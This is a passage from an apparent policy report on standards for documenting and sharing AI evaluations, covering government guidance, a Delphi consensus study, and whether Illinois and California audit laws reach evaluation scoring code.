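Several governments have asked for similar information. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) asks evaluators to state what they are measuring, how, and why the method suits the purpose, and to describe the context well enough for readers to judge how far the results generalise. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* summarises the NAAIMES guidance, which also asks evaluators to version and document their code. NIST covers the same topics in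 AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, which it released as a draft for public comment in 2026.

According to the UK AI Security Institute, members of the international network agree that evaluations should be transparent and in principle repeatable, but they have not settled what evaluators should share and what they should withhold. Deciding this is the hardest part of the problem, because an evaluator can document a hidden test thoroughly and still give outsiders no way to examine the questions.

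The organisers of the Evals-Consensus project have tried to reach agreement on good practice through a Delphi study, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds, seeing a summary of the group's answers between rounds. They set out the procedure in advance, which makes it harder to change the rules to get a preferred result. They invited people from government, universities, industry and evaluation practice. AI Evaluation Digest reports that by June 2026 they had published their first guidance, with a public statement of support from individuals and organisations. The guidance covers how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations.

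*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes another reporting format. Its systematic literature review was a starting point for a Delphi study of evaluation standards, probably the same one. By its own account, the review relied on highly cited work and subjective judgement, so newer or less popular ideas may have been less likely to reach the experts. Agreement among experts also doesn't show that a practice catches faults. Showing that would require comparing evaluations that follow the guidance with evaluations that don't.

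### Do the new laws reach evaluation code?

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require developers of leading models with annual revenue above $500 million to commission an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028 and publish a summary of it. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require an audit.

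MINT Research describes the Illinois duty as a compliance audit and doesn't mention evaluation code. A compliance audit checks whether a company met its obligations. Suppose a developer has promised to test each model for hacking skills before release. The auditor could confirm that the developer ran the test and acted on the score without reading the scoring code, so the audit could miss a scorer that rejects "4.00". A careful auditor might still ask to see the code, especially if a release depended on a narrow result, but that would be the auditor's choice unless regulators make it part of the standard.

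Under the Illinois law, the developer also hires its own auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year. Brundage has suggested requiring audited companies to pay for audits without choosing the auditor, or having the whole industry contribute to a fund. AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill and already does this kind of work, so it has an interest in how the system develops, but Brundage's proposal would limit the influence of the companies that pay.
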